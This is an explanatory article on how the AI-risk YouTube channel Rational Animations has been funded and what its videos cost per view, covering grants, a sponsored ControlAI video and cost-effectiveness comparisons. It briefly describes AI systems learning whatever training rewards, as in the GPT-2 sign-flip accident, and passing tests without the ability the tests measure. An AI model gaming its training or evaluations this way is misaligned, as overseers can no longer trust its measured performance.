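# How Rational Animations, a YouTube channel on AI risk, has been funded and what the money bought

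## The channel's start and its first grants, 2021 to 2022

Rational Animations is a YouTube channel that makes animated videos about artificial intelligence (AI), the risks it may pose to humanity, and ideas about clear thinking and doing good. Emanuele Ascani and Michela Biancini started it in February 2021. *Rational Animations YouTube Channel Stats* (vidIQ, 2025) records the channel's description of itself as a remote team of about 40 people, focused particularly on AI safety and AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act in line with human values. Ascani writes in *Rational Animations is a 501(c)(3) nonprofit* that the channel is now a US nonprofit with about 450,000 subscribers. The videos are free to watch, and philanthropists have paid for most of them, hoping that some viewers will come to take these risks seriously and a few will go on to work on them.

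*The True Story of How GPT-2 Became Maximally Lewd* (2024) is a fair example of the channel's AI risk explainers. It describes an accident at OpenAI, the company that later made ChatGPT. Researchers were training GPT-2, an early language model, to be helpful and decent when someone inadvertently flipped a minus sign, and the training began to reward the text it should have punished. The channel uses the accident to argue that an AI system learns what its training rewards, whatever its makers intended, so a tiny mistake can make a capable system go badly wrong.

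Ascani announced the channel in May 2021, under the forum name Writer, on the EA Forum and LessWrong. The EA Forum is the main discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. LessWrong is the home of the "rationality" community, whose members study how people reason badly and how they might reason better. The channel's stated mission was to bring both sets of ideas to a broader audience through high-quality animation and to organise fundraisers, and Ascani was keen to animate existing LessWrong articles. The announcement did not mention AI, and the first three animated videos were about Bitcoin, the halo effect (people credit the good-looking with other virtues) and the planning fallacy (people underestimate how long their projects will take).

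Ascani wrote and narrated the scripts, and one animator drew everything. The YouTube account already existed, and most of its audience at that point had come for videos Ascani had made as a teenager, including one of a working artificial neuron built in Minecraft.

In the announcement, Ascani promised not to advertise LessWrong or the EA Forum aggressively, and to stop linking to them directly if the channel grew big, because a flood of newcomers would spoil them. That promise is somewhat at odds with the reasons funders later gave for supporting the channel. One reader thought rationality made enemies easily and that effective altruism should keep some distance from it in public. Another praised the animation but found one video's argument thin and asked whether anyone outside the channel reviewed the scripts. The same reader passed on a warning from Ben Todd, a co-founder of the careers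 charity 80,000 Hours, that broad outreach is hard to reverse because a botched message stays in circulation and can harm years of later effort.

### The first $30,000, and the tip jar

By then the channel had already received $30,000, in April 2021, from the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund, a donor-supported fund for projects that help the movement grow or work better. Ascani planned to spend it on the animator's equipment, six months of salary, a narrator and perhaps some advertising.

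Buck Shlegeris, the fund manager who wrote up the decision in the EA Infrastructure Fund's grant report, *May 2021* (2021), was frank about the odds. The case rested on an analogy with Robert Miles, who runs a YouTube channel on AI safety. Shlegeris thought Miles did good partly by introducing people to the subject, and partly by giving those who had already heard five hours of it a sixth, which might draw them further in. Rational Animations' videos were "nowhere near as well-made", but the founders seemed dedicated, understood the ideas and wanted feedback, and that last trait made harmful content less likely. The most likely outcome, Shlegeris wrote, was that the channel would never produce much strong content. Even then its makers would have learned to make videos, which other projects might use. Any renewal would depend mostly on the quality of the work and not on views or subscribers.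 (Miles himself later became the channel's narrator.)

The first funder therefore made a small grant on the chance that two people would improve. It was one of 26 grants in a round that drew 58 serious applications, and another new channel, Jeroen Willems's *A Happier World*, got $24,000 for much the same reason.

By the spring of 2021, Ascani was also asking viewers for money through Patreon, a site where supporters pledge regular payments to creators. A forum reader pointed out that the channel's Patreon link led to a dead page. A Lifeboat Foundation repost shows that by January 2024 the video descriptions had a standing section for small donors, which listed Patreon, channel memberships (a monthly fee that viewers pay through YouTube) and Ko-fi, a site for tips. No dated figures for the number of patrons or the monthly sums seem to be public, so it is unclear how much of the animation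 this income has paid for.

### Open Philanthropy's call for outreach

Open Philanthropy, which would become the channel's most important grantmaker, began funding it that autumn. Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, mainly directs giving from the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It researches and recommends grants, and the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, pays many of them.

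Part of its money goes to what it calls capacity building. This means increasing the number of people who work on, or support work on, global catastrophic risks such as engineered pandemics and uncontrolled AI, rather than paying for the work itself. Open Philanthropy's *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI* gives a later version of the reasoning, centred on AI. It argues that AI may change civilisation within decades as much as the agricultural or industrial revolutions did, that it is unclear whether this will go well, and that people can do useful things about it now. If so, a shortage of people to do them is a problem that money might fix.

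In November 2021 Open Philanthropy recommended two grants to Rational Animations, totaling $285,000, to pay for animating videos about AI and AI risk, rationality, effective altruism and transformative technology. It used the same description, word for word, for a $1 million grant in 2023. The description lists AI first, though the channel did not quite see AI as its main topic in 2021. Two years later, Rational Animations (2023) wrote in a hiring notice that its highest-priority topic "is becoming AI Safety". It is hard to say whether the grants influenced this change. Ascani may simply have come to share the funders' worry, as many people in those circles did.

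The funder published only one sentence explaining the award, which says it had sought applications for outreach projects that would grow the community of people motivated to reduce global catastrophic risks. This appears to refer to a public call from July 2021, which contains the argument for funding such projects.

*Open Philanthropy is seeking proposals for outreach projects* (Asya Bergal and Claire Zabel, 2021) asked for two kinds of proposal. One was for programmes for gifted people aged 15 to 25, such as summer schools and workshops. The other was for projects to spread "high-quality, nuanced content" to large numbers of people, such as YouTube channels, podcasts, online courses, magazines and books. Bergal and Zabel again gave Miles's channel as one of the models.

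Their evidence came largely from a survey of about 200 people. Open Philanthropy's advisers had chosen them for their potential to do good work on the long-term future, and most had recently changed career in a direction the funder approved of. On average, they had first encountered effective altruism or something close to it at 20 and thought 16 would have been the best age. Open Philanthropy estimated that the writings of the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Peter Singer and of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, were all among the top ten influences on their careers. On one measure, Bostrom's work alone had 68% of the impact of the most influential organisation. When asked how to attract more people like themselves, 8% gave answers implying that exposure to the ideas would be enough.

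Bergal and Zabel concluded that sharing the ideas more widely could lead people to valuable careers even without a further programme to follow up. That is reasonable, but the survey gives little support for applying it to a YouTube channel. Everyone surveyed had already been persuaded, so the results can't show how many people read Bostrom and were unmoved. The influences it singled out were also bodies of written work, which take much more effort to get through than a ten-minute cartoon. Their evidence on video was mostly an impression from conversations that certain pieces of writing or videos had been central to many people's change of direction.

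They warned that careless content could alienate people who would otherwise have been sympathetic, which is close to what Ascani's forum critic had said two months earlier. They also suspected that many people would do more good with the same effort by spreading proven works than by creating new ones. Rational Animations fitted that rather well, since Ascani had wanted from the start to adapt other people's writing.

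The call invited projects with annual budgets in the millions. Bergal added in the comments that there was no set maximum and that the limit was the supply of promising applications. A year later, Open Philanthropy had counted 94 applications, about 24 of which were unrelated to effective altruism or longtermism (the view that improving the far future is a moral priority). Of the other 70, it had funded 25, rejected 28 and referred 15 to smaller funds. The grants totaled a little over $5 million, and the team was still asking for more and better applicants.

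### Two much larger awards

Rational Animations' $285,000 was modest by comparison. In January 2022 the same programme recommended about eight times as much, $2,320,000 over two years, to Should We Studio for animated videos introducing viewers to effective altruism. Open Philanthropy's *Should We Studio* has nearly the same sentence about having sought applications for outreach projects, so both grants very probably came from the 2021 call. If they did, Should We Studio received up to 46% of what the call paid out in its first year.

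Around the same time, Open Philanthropy signed a contract with Kurzgesagt, a German design studio that already ran one of the biggest educational channels on YouTube. The contract was worth €2,413,800 over two years, for videos on effective altruism and humanity's long-run future and for translating existing videos into other languages. Open Philanthropy's *Kurzgesagt* converts this to $2,649,936, and another version of its record gives $2,855,224. The contract was therefore nine or ten times the size of the Rational Animations award, depending on the figure used. Zabel, who had co-written the call, was the investigator. The call's first hypothetical example of a good content project was a collaboration with high-profile YouTube creators, but nothing in the contract's description links it to the call.

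All three awards paid for online video, mostly animation, on the theory that people may act on these ideas if they meet them in an attractive form. Kurzgesagt already had a vast audience, and Should We Studio got a professional studio's budget for two years before it had shown much. Rational Animations had neither that audience nor that budget, and its grant was closer to a trial.

The sizes of the grants did not predict which group the funder would keep supporting. In October 2023 Should We Studio received a further $245,000, which the grant notes in Longterm Wiki's *Should We Studio* describe as an "exit grant", meaning that the funder does not plan to continue its support. Rational Animations went on to receive much larger grants. After both channels made videos promoting *What We Owe the Future*, a 2022 book on longtermism, a reader on the EA Forum judged the Rational Animations video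 significantly better and credited the script. This is only one fan's view, but it suggests that having a tenth of the money did not necessarily make Rational Animations' work proportionately worse.

### The FTX money

The next grant, $400,000 from the Future Fund, was bigger than all the earlier ones combined. The fund's archived list of grants gives its purpose as making animated videos that explain rationality and effective altruism to a broader audience. The Future Fund was the longtermist grantmaking arm of FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, and it opened to the public in late February 2022 with an unusually fast and generous process. By June it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, according to FTX Future Fund (2022). Its open call had drawn more than 1,700 applications in three weeks, of which it funded 69, or 4%.

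In spring 2022 Ascani, commenting as Writer, complained that FTX had not given an answer expected by 20 April or replied to a follow-up message. Ascani later confirmed that the matter had "resolved" after an email from the fund. The comments don't establish whether or when the money arrived.

By September the channel was spending much more. Rational Animations announced a script contest with prizes of $5,000 and said that it had just hired nine animators, after a single person had animated every previous video, and that it had the budget to hire outside studios too. Nine salaries would have used up what remained of $285,000 fairly quickly, so it seems likely that the channel had received at least part of the FTX grant by then, or that Ascani was counting on it.

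Two months later FTX collapsed. In *How the FTX crash damaged the Altruistic Agency*, the head of another grantee described getting confirmation on 9 November that the Future Fund had stopped its payouts, with part of a grant still unpaid. Rational Animations seems not to have published a comparable account, and the public record doesn't show whether the channel received the full $400,000. The closest evidence is an undated comment that Writer made some time after the contest opened, while looking for a scriptwriter, a fact-checker and other contractors: "We have funding until at least ~ March." The comment is equally consistent with a grant cut short and one paid in full to a team whose costs had suddenly risen.

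## The large grants, their revision and the search for other money, 2023 to 2026

In May 2023, Open Philanthropy recommended a $1,000,000 grant to Rational Animations, three and a half times what it had awarded the channel in 2021. In February 2024, it recommended another €2,740,000 (about $2,980,355) over two years, more than all the channel's earlier grants combined.

Both awards reused the 2021 description, which mentions only "animation costs". Taken literally, this covers drawing but not scripts, narration or advertising, though it is unclear how strictly anyone read it.

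Open Philanthropy published only two sentences about each award, one giving its purpose and one noting that the grant followed earlier support and fell within its work on growing the community of people focused on global catastrophic risks. In 2021 it had at least explained that it was looking for outreach projects. By 2023 it had two years of videos to judge, but it published nothing about their quality, their audience or whether anyone had changed career as a result. Buck Shlegeris had explained a $30,000 grant in far more detail than Open Philanthropy explained nearly $4 million. Open Philanthropy presumably had a fuller case internally, and a renewal on this scale suggests that its staff liked what they saw, but outsiders can't check.

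The funder was also still backing Kurzgesagt, another animation studio. Longterm Wiki's *Ambitious Impact* lists grants to Kurzgesagt of $3 million for short-form videos in March 2022 and $1.7 million for video production in May 2023, the same month as Rational Animations' $1 million grant. The 2024 award to Rational Animations, which had started with a trial-sized grant, was as first published larger than Kurzgesagt's 2023 grant.

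### How the 2024 grant shrank

Open Philanthropy kept the figure of €2,740,000 when it replaced the description of the focus area with a new name, Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building. But Good Ventures' *Rational Animations* (2024) gives the amount as €1,370,000, or about $1,495,355, which is exactly half the earlier figure in euros. The only comment on the change is that the amount "was updated in January 2025". A later version of the funder's record, updated in October 2025, puts the grant at €1,379,162, or $1,505,355.

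Neither Open Philanthropy nor Good Ventures seems to have given a reason for either change, but there is a clue in the amounts. The halved grant converts at exactly 1.0915 dollars to the euro, which looks like an actual day's exchange rate. Subtracting the halved grant from the original dollar figure leaves $1,485,000, which is suspiciously round.

The simplest explanation is that Open Philanthropy had planned two yearly payments of €1,370,000, and recorded the first in dollars at the actual exchange rate and the second as a round dollar estimate. On this reading, it removed the second payment from the record in January 2025, about when that payment would have been due. The October change fits this explanation, because it added exactly $10,000 and raised the euro figure by the equivalent at the same 1.0915 rate. It looks like a small top-up to the first payment, and did not restore the second.

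All of this is inferred from arithmetic, and one detail counts against it. Good Ventures still describes the smaller grant as running "over two years", which would mean the channel had to make half the money last just as long. The 2024 grant as first published was worth about $124,000 a month, and the 2023 grant about $111,000 a month if it was meant to last until the next one. Half the 2024 grant over two years is only about $63,000 a month, which would have meant a much smaller studio. It seems more likely that the channel spent the money at the old rate for one year and that nobody updated the description.

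Why the second payment disappeared is a different question, and there are several plausible answers:

- Open Philanthropy may have decided that the second year wasn't worth the money.
- The channel may have needed less because it had found another donor.
- The funder may have moved the money into a new grant, perhaps to a different legal entity. Ascani's announcement that the channel had become a US nonprofit gives some support to this. It mentions about 450,000 subscribers, and the channel had 351,000 in April 2025, so the change probably came after the revision.

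The note by itself is not a sign of trouble. Longterm Wiki reproduces an entry for a farm animal welfare grant with a similar note, dated July 2025 and also unexplained, so the funder evidently corrects its records from time to time. The entries for Rational Animations also lack the "exit grant" label that Open Philanthropy had given Should We Studio's last award. But this correction removed exactly half of a two-year grant after eleven months, which is more than a clerical change. The channel either lost the money or got it in some way that the public record of this grant doesn't show.

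### Paid work

By May 2024, at least eight months before the revision, the channel was looking for customers. In *Rational Animations offers animation production and writing*, a post on the EA Forum, it offered to take on a whole animation project or any single stage of one, from storyboards and visual development to editing. It also offered writing, including turning research into explainers, stories or screenplays. When a reader asked whether it had a particular kind of client in mind, such as other studios, industry or altruistic causes, Writer replied that it wasn't committing to any niche.

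Open Philanthropy had just promised the channel almost $3 million, so the offer can't have been a response to the cut unless Ascani already expected it. A studio with about 40 people probably has quiet weeks in some departments, since storyboard artists finish their part of a film long before the compositors start. Selling that time would make sense with or without a funding problem. It would also make the channel less dependent on one grantmaker, which grantees had reason to want after the FTX collapse.

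The offer was still in the channel's description in April 2025. No client list, price or income figure seems to be public, so it is unclear whether the sideline ever earned much.

Advertising on the videos has brought in little compared with the grants. In April 2025 vidIQ estimated the channel's YouTube earnings at between $454 and $1,400 a month. Even the top of that range is about 1% of the monthly value of the 2024 grant as first published. The same estimates imply earnings of between $1.60 and $4.70 per thousand views. At those rates, the 22.9 million views the channel had by then would have earned between about $36,000 and $108,000 in total.

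OutlierKit's *Rational Animations YouTube channel analysis*, from August 2026, gives an even lower estimate of $70 to $228 a month, including sponsorship. Both companies' figures are automated guesses from public data, made without access to the channel's accounts. OutlierKit's sponsorship estimate is especially unreliable because the company can't see private deals. But the guesses would have to be too low by a factor of 50 or more for advertising to cover the studio's costs.

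Some makers of AI videos earn enough to support themselves. Austin and Abramovitch, in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, put the revenue of the interview podcast *Cognitive Revolution* at about $500,000 over two years, mostly from sponsors and YouTube. They expect the best work in the field to pay for itself eventually. Hand-made animation, however, takes many more people to produce than a podcast, which needs only a host, a guest and an editor.

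### The ControlAI video

The clearest case of outside support for a particular video is *What happens if AI just keeps getting smarter?*, which Rational Animations released on 2 May 2025. The channel made it with ControlAI, a group that campaigns for governments to act on the risk of human extinction from AI. According to the channel's announcement, *RA x ControlAI video*, staff writer Arthur Frost and ControlAI's Andrea Miotti adapted the script from *The Compendium*, a long online statement of the case for extinction risk, and ControlAI gave extensive feedback over several rounds.

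The video traces AI progress from 2019 to machines far beyond human understanding, and argues that the default path ends in extinction. It raises the option of stopping, or at least slowing down, until people know how to control such systems. Near the end, the narrator thanks "our friends at ControlAI for making this explainer possible" and says viewers can watch it because of ControlAI's support. The narrator then asks viewers to visit ControlAI's website and join its movement.

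"Support" very probably means money, although neither side seems to have published the amount. The narrator also assures viewers that the subject "has always been important to us", apparently anticipating the charge that the channel was now saying what it was paid to say.

A milder form of that charge appeared in the comments under the LessWrong copy of *RA x ControlAI video*. A commenter who appears to be on the LessWrong team liked the video but wished it had ended with a general overview of what people can do about AI risk. The commenter had particular reservations about ControlAI, and worried that viewers who followed the link might later come across campaigns against deepfakes from people who mainly wanted to slow AI down and weren't open about it. The commenter thought those viewers would feel used and that cooperation on AI risk would become harder. The commenter also favoured avoiding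 such endorsements in general, and said that LessWrong keeps advertisements and job postings for specific organisations off its front page.

In its reply, the channel conceded part of this, saying that a general ending would have aged better because it would not have tied the video to one group's reputation or to one action that seemed good at the time. It then asked whether the objection was to ControlAI or would apply to any organisation. That is a fair question, since almost any concrete advice to viewers will involve some organisation. But the exchange shows a drawback of this kind of funding. In its published descriptions, Open Philanthropy asks only for videos on certain topics, whereas ControlAI's support came with a co-written script and a recruitment appeal.

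Readers of the same thread found two factual errors. One was the script's claim that the founders of "every top AI company" have spoken out about extinction risk. A reader knew of no such statement from Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese lab DeepSeek. The channel replied that it had written the line before DeepSeek became a leading lab and had failed to update it.

The other, more technical slip was to show the universal approximation theorem on screen while the narrator argues that a large enough AI model should be able to do any intellectual task a human can. Roughly, the theorem states that a big enough neural network can imitate any continuous function as closely as you like. Readers objected that polynomials and enormous lookup tables can do this too, so the theorem doesn't show anything about how well a trained network will handle cases it hasn't seen. The channel later agreed that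 the criticism seemed broadly right and called the error an honest mistake, though the script's main author still disagreed. Neither slip seems to have been the sponsor's doing, but they suggest that several rounds of feedback from a campaign group can't replace a critical outside reader, which a forum commenter had asked for in 2021.

### Other donors

Two smaller sources of money for AI safety video, Manifund and the Long-Term Future Fund, would have been natural places for the channel to apply. Manifund is a website where people list projects for public donations and for grants from "regrantors", individuals who distribute a budget the site gives them. Austin and Abramovitch, who both work with the site, say AI safety videos have been among its most popular projects. The Long-Term Future Fund, a donor-supported fund for reducing catastrophic risks, gave Robert Miles around $300,000 over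 three years.

There is no sign that Manifund or the Long-Term Future Fund supported Rational Animations. Searches by name found no Manifund listing by the channel and no award from the Long-Term Future Fund, though the fund's own grants database would be a better test. Ascani's EA Forum profile, under the name Writer, links to a page on Impact Markets, a site meant to connect charitable projects with donors. This suggests some interest in a wider group of supporters, but there is no public figure for what the page raised, if anything.

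These sources would probably not have been enough to keep the studio going anyway. All the money the Long-Term Future Fund gave Miles would have funded Rational Animations for about ten weeks at the rate of the original 2024 grant. One maker of short videos, commenting under Austin and Abramovitch's article, put the cost of a Manifund grant at $2,000 a week. That amount is useful to someone filming alone but would not help a team of 40 much.

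The Long-Term Future Fund has since closed and no longer takes applications or donations. Its parent organisation, EA Funds, announced in *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed* that it was launching a Transformative AI Fund in its place.

### Adding up the record

The table below lists the grants with a public amount, using the latest figure for 2024.

| Date | Funder | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund | $30,000 |
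| November 2021 | Open Philanthropy (two grants) | $285,000 |
| 2022 | FTX Future Fund (full payment unconfirmed) | $400,000 |
| May 2023 | Open Philanthropy | $1,000,000 |
| February 2024 | Open Philanthropy (first published as $2,980,355) | $1,505,355 |
| | **Total** | **$3,220,355** |

Open Philanthropy contributed $2,790,355. In September 2025, Austin and Abramovitch estimated what various channels had cost and put Open Philanthropy's contribution at nearly the same figure, $2.785 million. They added the $400,000 from FTX and about 10% for donors they might have missed, for a total of roughly $3.5 million. The channel then corrected them, and they reported that it had "spent more and received more grants", totaling $4,395,132.

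Open Philanthropy and FTX together account for $3,190,355 of that total, which leaves about $1.2 million, more than a quarter, unexplained. Neither the $30,000 from 2021 nor the channel's lifetime advertising revenue would explain much of the gap.

Restoring the original 2024 figure doesn't resolve the discrepancy, because the Open Philanthropy and FTX grants would then come to $4,665,355, about $270,000 more than the channel's total. Leaving out the FTX money as well would put the listed grants less than $100,000 short of that total, and small donations and advertising could plausibly cover the rest. But this requires both that FTX paid nothing (or that the channel had to return the money) and that Open Philanthropy's second payment arrived by some route that its record of the grant omits. With this many uncertain amounts, some combination was likely to come close to the total by chance.

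It is also unclear whether the $4,395,132 is the total of the grants or of the spending. If it is spending, part of the missing $1.2 million could be income from clients and sponsors, including ControlAI. Part of it might not be cash, because Austin and Abramovitch wanted the full cost of each channel and generally asked people who worked unpaid to count their time at a market salary. If it is grants, one or more donors gave the channel a large sum that nobody has announced. The phrase "received more grants" makes grants the more natural reading, and a private donor who covered some of the shortfall left in January 2025 would be consistent with it, but there is no direct evidence of one.

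Open Philanthropy probably supplied a little under two-thirds of the money, going by its latest figures. It is still by far the largest known funder, but the channel has depended on it somewhat less than a list of public grants would suggest.

### The position in 2026

The two-year grant from February 2024 ended in early 2026. There is no known new grant to the channel from late 2025 or 2026, and no known public appeal for funds. But the channel uploaded a video in July 2026 and had 470,000 subscribers in August, according to OutlierKit, so someone is presumably paying the animators. The money could come from Coefficient Giving, through a grant it hasn't published yet, from the unidentified source of the missing $1.2 million, or from clients.

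The channel's new nonprofit status should eventually make its funding easier to establish. US nonprofits of its kind generally have to file public yearly returns, most of which show total income and spending, though the public versions usually don't name donors.

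## What the money bought in audience, and at what cost

By April 2025, after four years of grants, the Rational Animations channel had 46 videos, 351,000 subscribers and 22.9 million views, according to vidIQ. In August 2026 OutlierKit counted 470,000 subscribers and 34.2 million views. About a third of the channel's lifetime views came in those 16 months, when it averaged about 23,000 views a day, up from about 10,000 in spring 2025.

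Part of this growth probably comes from Shorts, YouTube's format for brief vertical clips. OutlierKit counted 118 videos, 72 more than vidIQ, but the channel releases a full-length video only about once every three months, so most of the additions are presumably Shorts. OutlierKit attributes about 9.2 million lifetime views, 27% of the total, to Shorts. If that is even roughly right, Shorts explain much of the increase. Drew Spartz, who runs the AI safety channel *AI Species*, estimates that advertisers and sponsors pay 10 to 100 times less for a short-form view than for a long-form one.

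The totals also include views that the grants probably didn't pay for. The account dates from 2011, and its most-watched video, with 5.5 million views, is "epic conway's game of life". (Conway's Game of Life is a simulation in which simple rules make patterns of cells grow and die on a grid.) The video's date is uncertain, but it looks like one that Ascani made as a teenager. If so, about one in six of the channel's views had nothing to do with the grants.

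The funded videos have smaller audiences, though still large ones for the subject. The ControlAI video had about 1.4 million views by September 2025. "Do they know that we know that they know?", about common knowledge, has 659,000. "What a 100-year-old horse teaches us about AI" has 456,000. It uses the story of Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from people, to explain how AI models can pass tests without having the ability the tests are meant to measure. Based on OutlierKit's figures, a typical recent video gets about 244,000 views.

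### The cost of a video

In September 2025 the channel gave its total as $4,395,132, which is about $96,000 for each of the 46 videos. The videos averaged 11.4 minutes, so each finished minute cost about $8,400.

This rough average probably understates what a video costs now, because the 46 videos include the early ones that a single animator drew on a $30,000 grant, and perhaps some that Ascani made as a teenager for nothing. Some time after Robert Miles became the narrator, an EA Forum reader counted eight videos in a year of uploads. At the 2023 grant's rate of roughly $111,000 a month, eight videos a year would cost about $167,000 each. That estimate may be too high, since some of the money presumably paid for films that weren't finished yet, and some of the staff's time may have gone to outside clients.

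Either figure is normal for a polished video on this subject. 80,000 Hours spent about $126,000 on a video for its channel *AI in Context*. It spent $50,750 of that on production and the rest on staff time. But the video had about 4.5 million views by September 2025, judging by one reader's views-per-dollar calculation. That is around a fifth of Rational Animations' total as of April 2025, for about 3% of the money.

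### How Austin and Abramovitch measured value for money

Austin and Abramovitch compared the channels systematically in September 2025. Marcus Abramovitch, who did most of the calculation, wanted a public unit for AI safety work like the ones global health charities use, such as the cost of a year of healthy life. For video, he chose the viewer-minute, which is one minute watched by one person.

Abramovitch estimated each channel's total watch time by multiplying each video's views by its length and taking 33% of the result. This watch-through rate, the average share of a video that viewers watch, came from conversations with creators. He used creators' own viewing data where they sent it, but for Rational Animations he used the 33% rate.

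He subtracted advertising and sponsorship income from a channel's costs. He counted unpaid work as a cost because nobody works unpaid forever, so a channel whose maker takes no salary will eventually cost more.

A minute of attention from a future AI researcher is presumably worth more to a funder than a minute from someone half asleep, so Austin and Abramovitch then adjusted for quality. The full formula for quality-adjusted viewer-minutes (QAVM) is:

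QAVM = views × length × watch-through rate × Qa × Qf × Qm

- **Qa** is the quality of the audience. A random sample of humanity scores 1, and the score goes up if the viewers are more influential, richer or at a turning point in their careers. Most scores should be between 1 and 10, but an audience consisting only of the US president might score a billion.
- **Qf** is the fidelity of the message, meaning how well the video gets its point across and how much the point matters. The average Miles video scores 1. If you would trade three minutes of some other video for one minute of Miles, the other video scores a third.
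- **Qm** is the message's agreement with the evaluator's own values, from −1 to 1. Someone who most wants viewers to take up careers in AI safety, and cares half as much about pausing AI, would give a video calling for a pause 0.5.

Abramovitch called Qm perhaps the most subjective of the three, and invited readers to copy the spreadsheet and enter their own scores.

### The channel's result

On the April 2025 figures, 22.9 million views × 11.41 minutes × 0.33 comes to about 86 million viewer-minutes. Dividing by $4,395,132 gives about 20 viewer-minutes per dollar. This treats every video as average in length and omits views gained over the summer. Michael Dickens, a reader who reworked the spreadsheet in the comments, published relative scores that imply about 25 to 28 viewer-minutes per dollar.

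In their quality adjustment, Austin and Abramovitch gave the channel's audience a score of 4. Only Miles's channel seems to have scored above 0.5 for fidelity, and the message score can't exceed 1, so the three factors together can at most double the result. Rational Animations therefore gets no more than about 40 to 56 QAVM per dollar.

Rational Animations had the most views of about ten channels but ranked eighth in viewer-minutes per dollar, with or without adjusting for quality. Austin and Abramovitch estimate that good channels produce 150 to 300 quality-adjusted viewer-minutes per dollar. Mox, which cited the cost-effectiveness of AI safety video to promote a fellowship for new creators, put the average at about 120 viewer-minutes per dollar before adjusting for quality.

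The channel compares better with other ways to buy attention. Promoting an existing video on YouTube costs about 3 cents for 15 seconds of viewing, or about 8 viewer-minutes per dollar. A Super Bowl advertisement gets about the same, at $8 million for 30 seconds in front of 120 million people. Paying people the average global income of about $6 an hour to watch would get 10 viewer-minutes per dollar. Rational Animations gets two or three times as much as any of these, and those figures exclude the cost of making something to show. People also choose to watch a cartoon, whereas an advertisement interrupts them. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, wrote in the comments that he would be "pretty shocked" if paid advertisements reached equally good viewers.

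### Why so many views ranked so low

Abramovitch's explanation was that the channel spends "a boatload of money", more than all the others combined. That comparison is plausible, since the costs that Austin, Abramovitch and their commenters mention for five other channels and one TikTok account total about $2.6 million. But high spending only partly explains the ratio, because a larger budget lowers it only if the audience doesn't grow in proportion. Rational Animations would have needed about 158 million views to match the *AI in Context* video's 36 views per dollar.

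The EA Forum reader who counted the uploads thought the channel had the staff and budget to make high-quality videos but lacked a consistent brand. The reader argued that educational channels often become popular when viewers connect with one likeable person, such as Tom Scott or the presenter of *Veritasium*, and recommended that Rational Animations settle on a single face or voice and hide or remake the early videos that Miles didn't narrate. The reader also wanted fewer cartoon dogs and cats. Of the year's eight videos, the three with animals in the thumbnail were the least viewed.

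That split would happen by chance only about once in 56 times, but the reader noticed the pattern after looking for one, and eight videos on different topics are weak evidence. The argument about presenters is stronger, although Kurzgesagt built its audience without showing a presenter. A familiar voice may be enough, and Rational Animations has had one since Miles took over the narration, but viewers may know it as the voice of Miles's own channel.

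### Is the audience really worth a third of Miles's?

Before any quality adjustment, Miles's channel scored 31.6 viewer-minutes per dollar in Austin and Abramovitch's original estimate, not much more than Rational Animations. The quality scores widened the gap to roughly seven times or more. Miles scored 12 for audience and Rational Animations scored 4. His fidelity score was also at least twice as high, partly because his videos were the standard for fidelity.

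Michaël Trazzi, who makes AI safety videos, thought the audience gap was too wide. He argued that people think of Miles first because Miles was the earliest AI safety YouTuber and is one of the few who appear on camera. Nick Laing, another commenter, thought 12 was too high and that Rational Animations deserved a higher score. But he was also "gobsmacked" that the channel had spent over $4 million and said he would rather fund *AI in Context*.

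Abramovitch replied that he had asked roughly 50 people which AI safety creators they watched or liked best, and that all of them named Miles first. Three said they worked in AI safety because of his videos. Abramovitch thought this might justify an even higher score.

The poll is weaker evidence than it sounds. Abramovitch later said he had messaged four people who work in AI safety and asked the other 46 or so at Mox, a venue linked to the project, and at a social event called Taco Tuesday. He accepted that this tilted the sample towards San Francisco and AI safety. More importantly, the poll measured how many people in this circle know Miles, but the audience score depends on how many of Miles's viewers are people like them. A channel can be famous among researchers and still have mostly ordinary viewers, and a channel with far more views could reach more researchers without being anyone's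 first answer. The three career changes are better evidence, but nobody seems to have looked for similar changes among Rational Animations' viewers in the same way.

The 4 also looks low by Abramovitch's other benchmark. He pointed out that income per person in the US is about seven times the world average, so an average American might score 7. People who choose to watch English-language cartoons about AI alignment should probably score at least that high.

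### Corrections to the data

Miles then commented that Austin and Abramovitch had underestimated his cost-effectiveness by a factor of about 12 to 15. They had put his costs at $1 million, but he could find only about $300,000 in grants. His channel's watch time was 46.4 million minutes, not the 31.6 million they had estimated. They had also left out his appearances on Computerphile, a popular computer science channel, which he estimated at another 97.3 million minutes.

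Some of this is debatable. Austin replied that the $1 million was meant to include the value of Miles's time, and another commenter noted that some of his grants had paid for projects other than videos. Crediting Miles's grants with an audience that Computerphile had built is also generous. But even with the $1 million and without Computerphile, the corrected figure is 46 viewer-minutes per dollar, and with everything counted Miles's way it is nearly 480. Either way, the correction leaves Rational Animations further behind him than before.

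Trazzi found other errors. The viewer-minutes for his TikTok videos were too low by a factor of about ten. For the podcast of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, Abramovitch had counted the 17 million views of the institute's whole channel, but the podcast had only about 1 million. At the same $500,000 cost, correcting this would cut the podcast from about 35 views per dollar to 2, below Rational Animations. Correcting the TikTok figure could easily lift Trazzi above Rational Animations. With errors this large in other rows, it matters little whether Rational Animations ranks seventh, eighth or ninth.

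### Counting views instead of minutes

Several readers objected to treating every minute as equally valuable. Jeff Kaufman would rather have 100 million people watch a two-minute introduction than 4 million watch an hour, since the most important points come first in a good video. Abramovitch wasn't sure which of those he preferred, but he would choose 5 or 6 million people watching the hour over 100 million watching the introduction. He doubted that anyone had ever taken action because of a one-minute clip.

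Dickens suspected that a viewer's hundredth minute matters far less than the first, so he also ranked the channels by views per dollar. Trazzi's TikTok account came first with 217, followed by *AI in Context* with 36 and *AI Species* with 35. Miles got 7. Rational Animations got 5, which put it ninth of ten, ahead only of the debate show *Doom Debates*. It was also ninth when Dickens combined views and minutes, whether he used a simple average or a geometric mean, which gives less weight to extreme results like TikTok's. So counting minutes doesn't explain the channel's low rank. Its videos are of ordinary length for YouTube, and a measure that favours shorter or longer ones mostly helps other channels.

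### The next dollar, and views that keep coming

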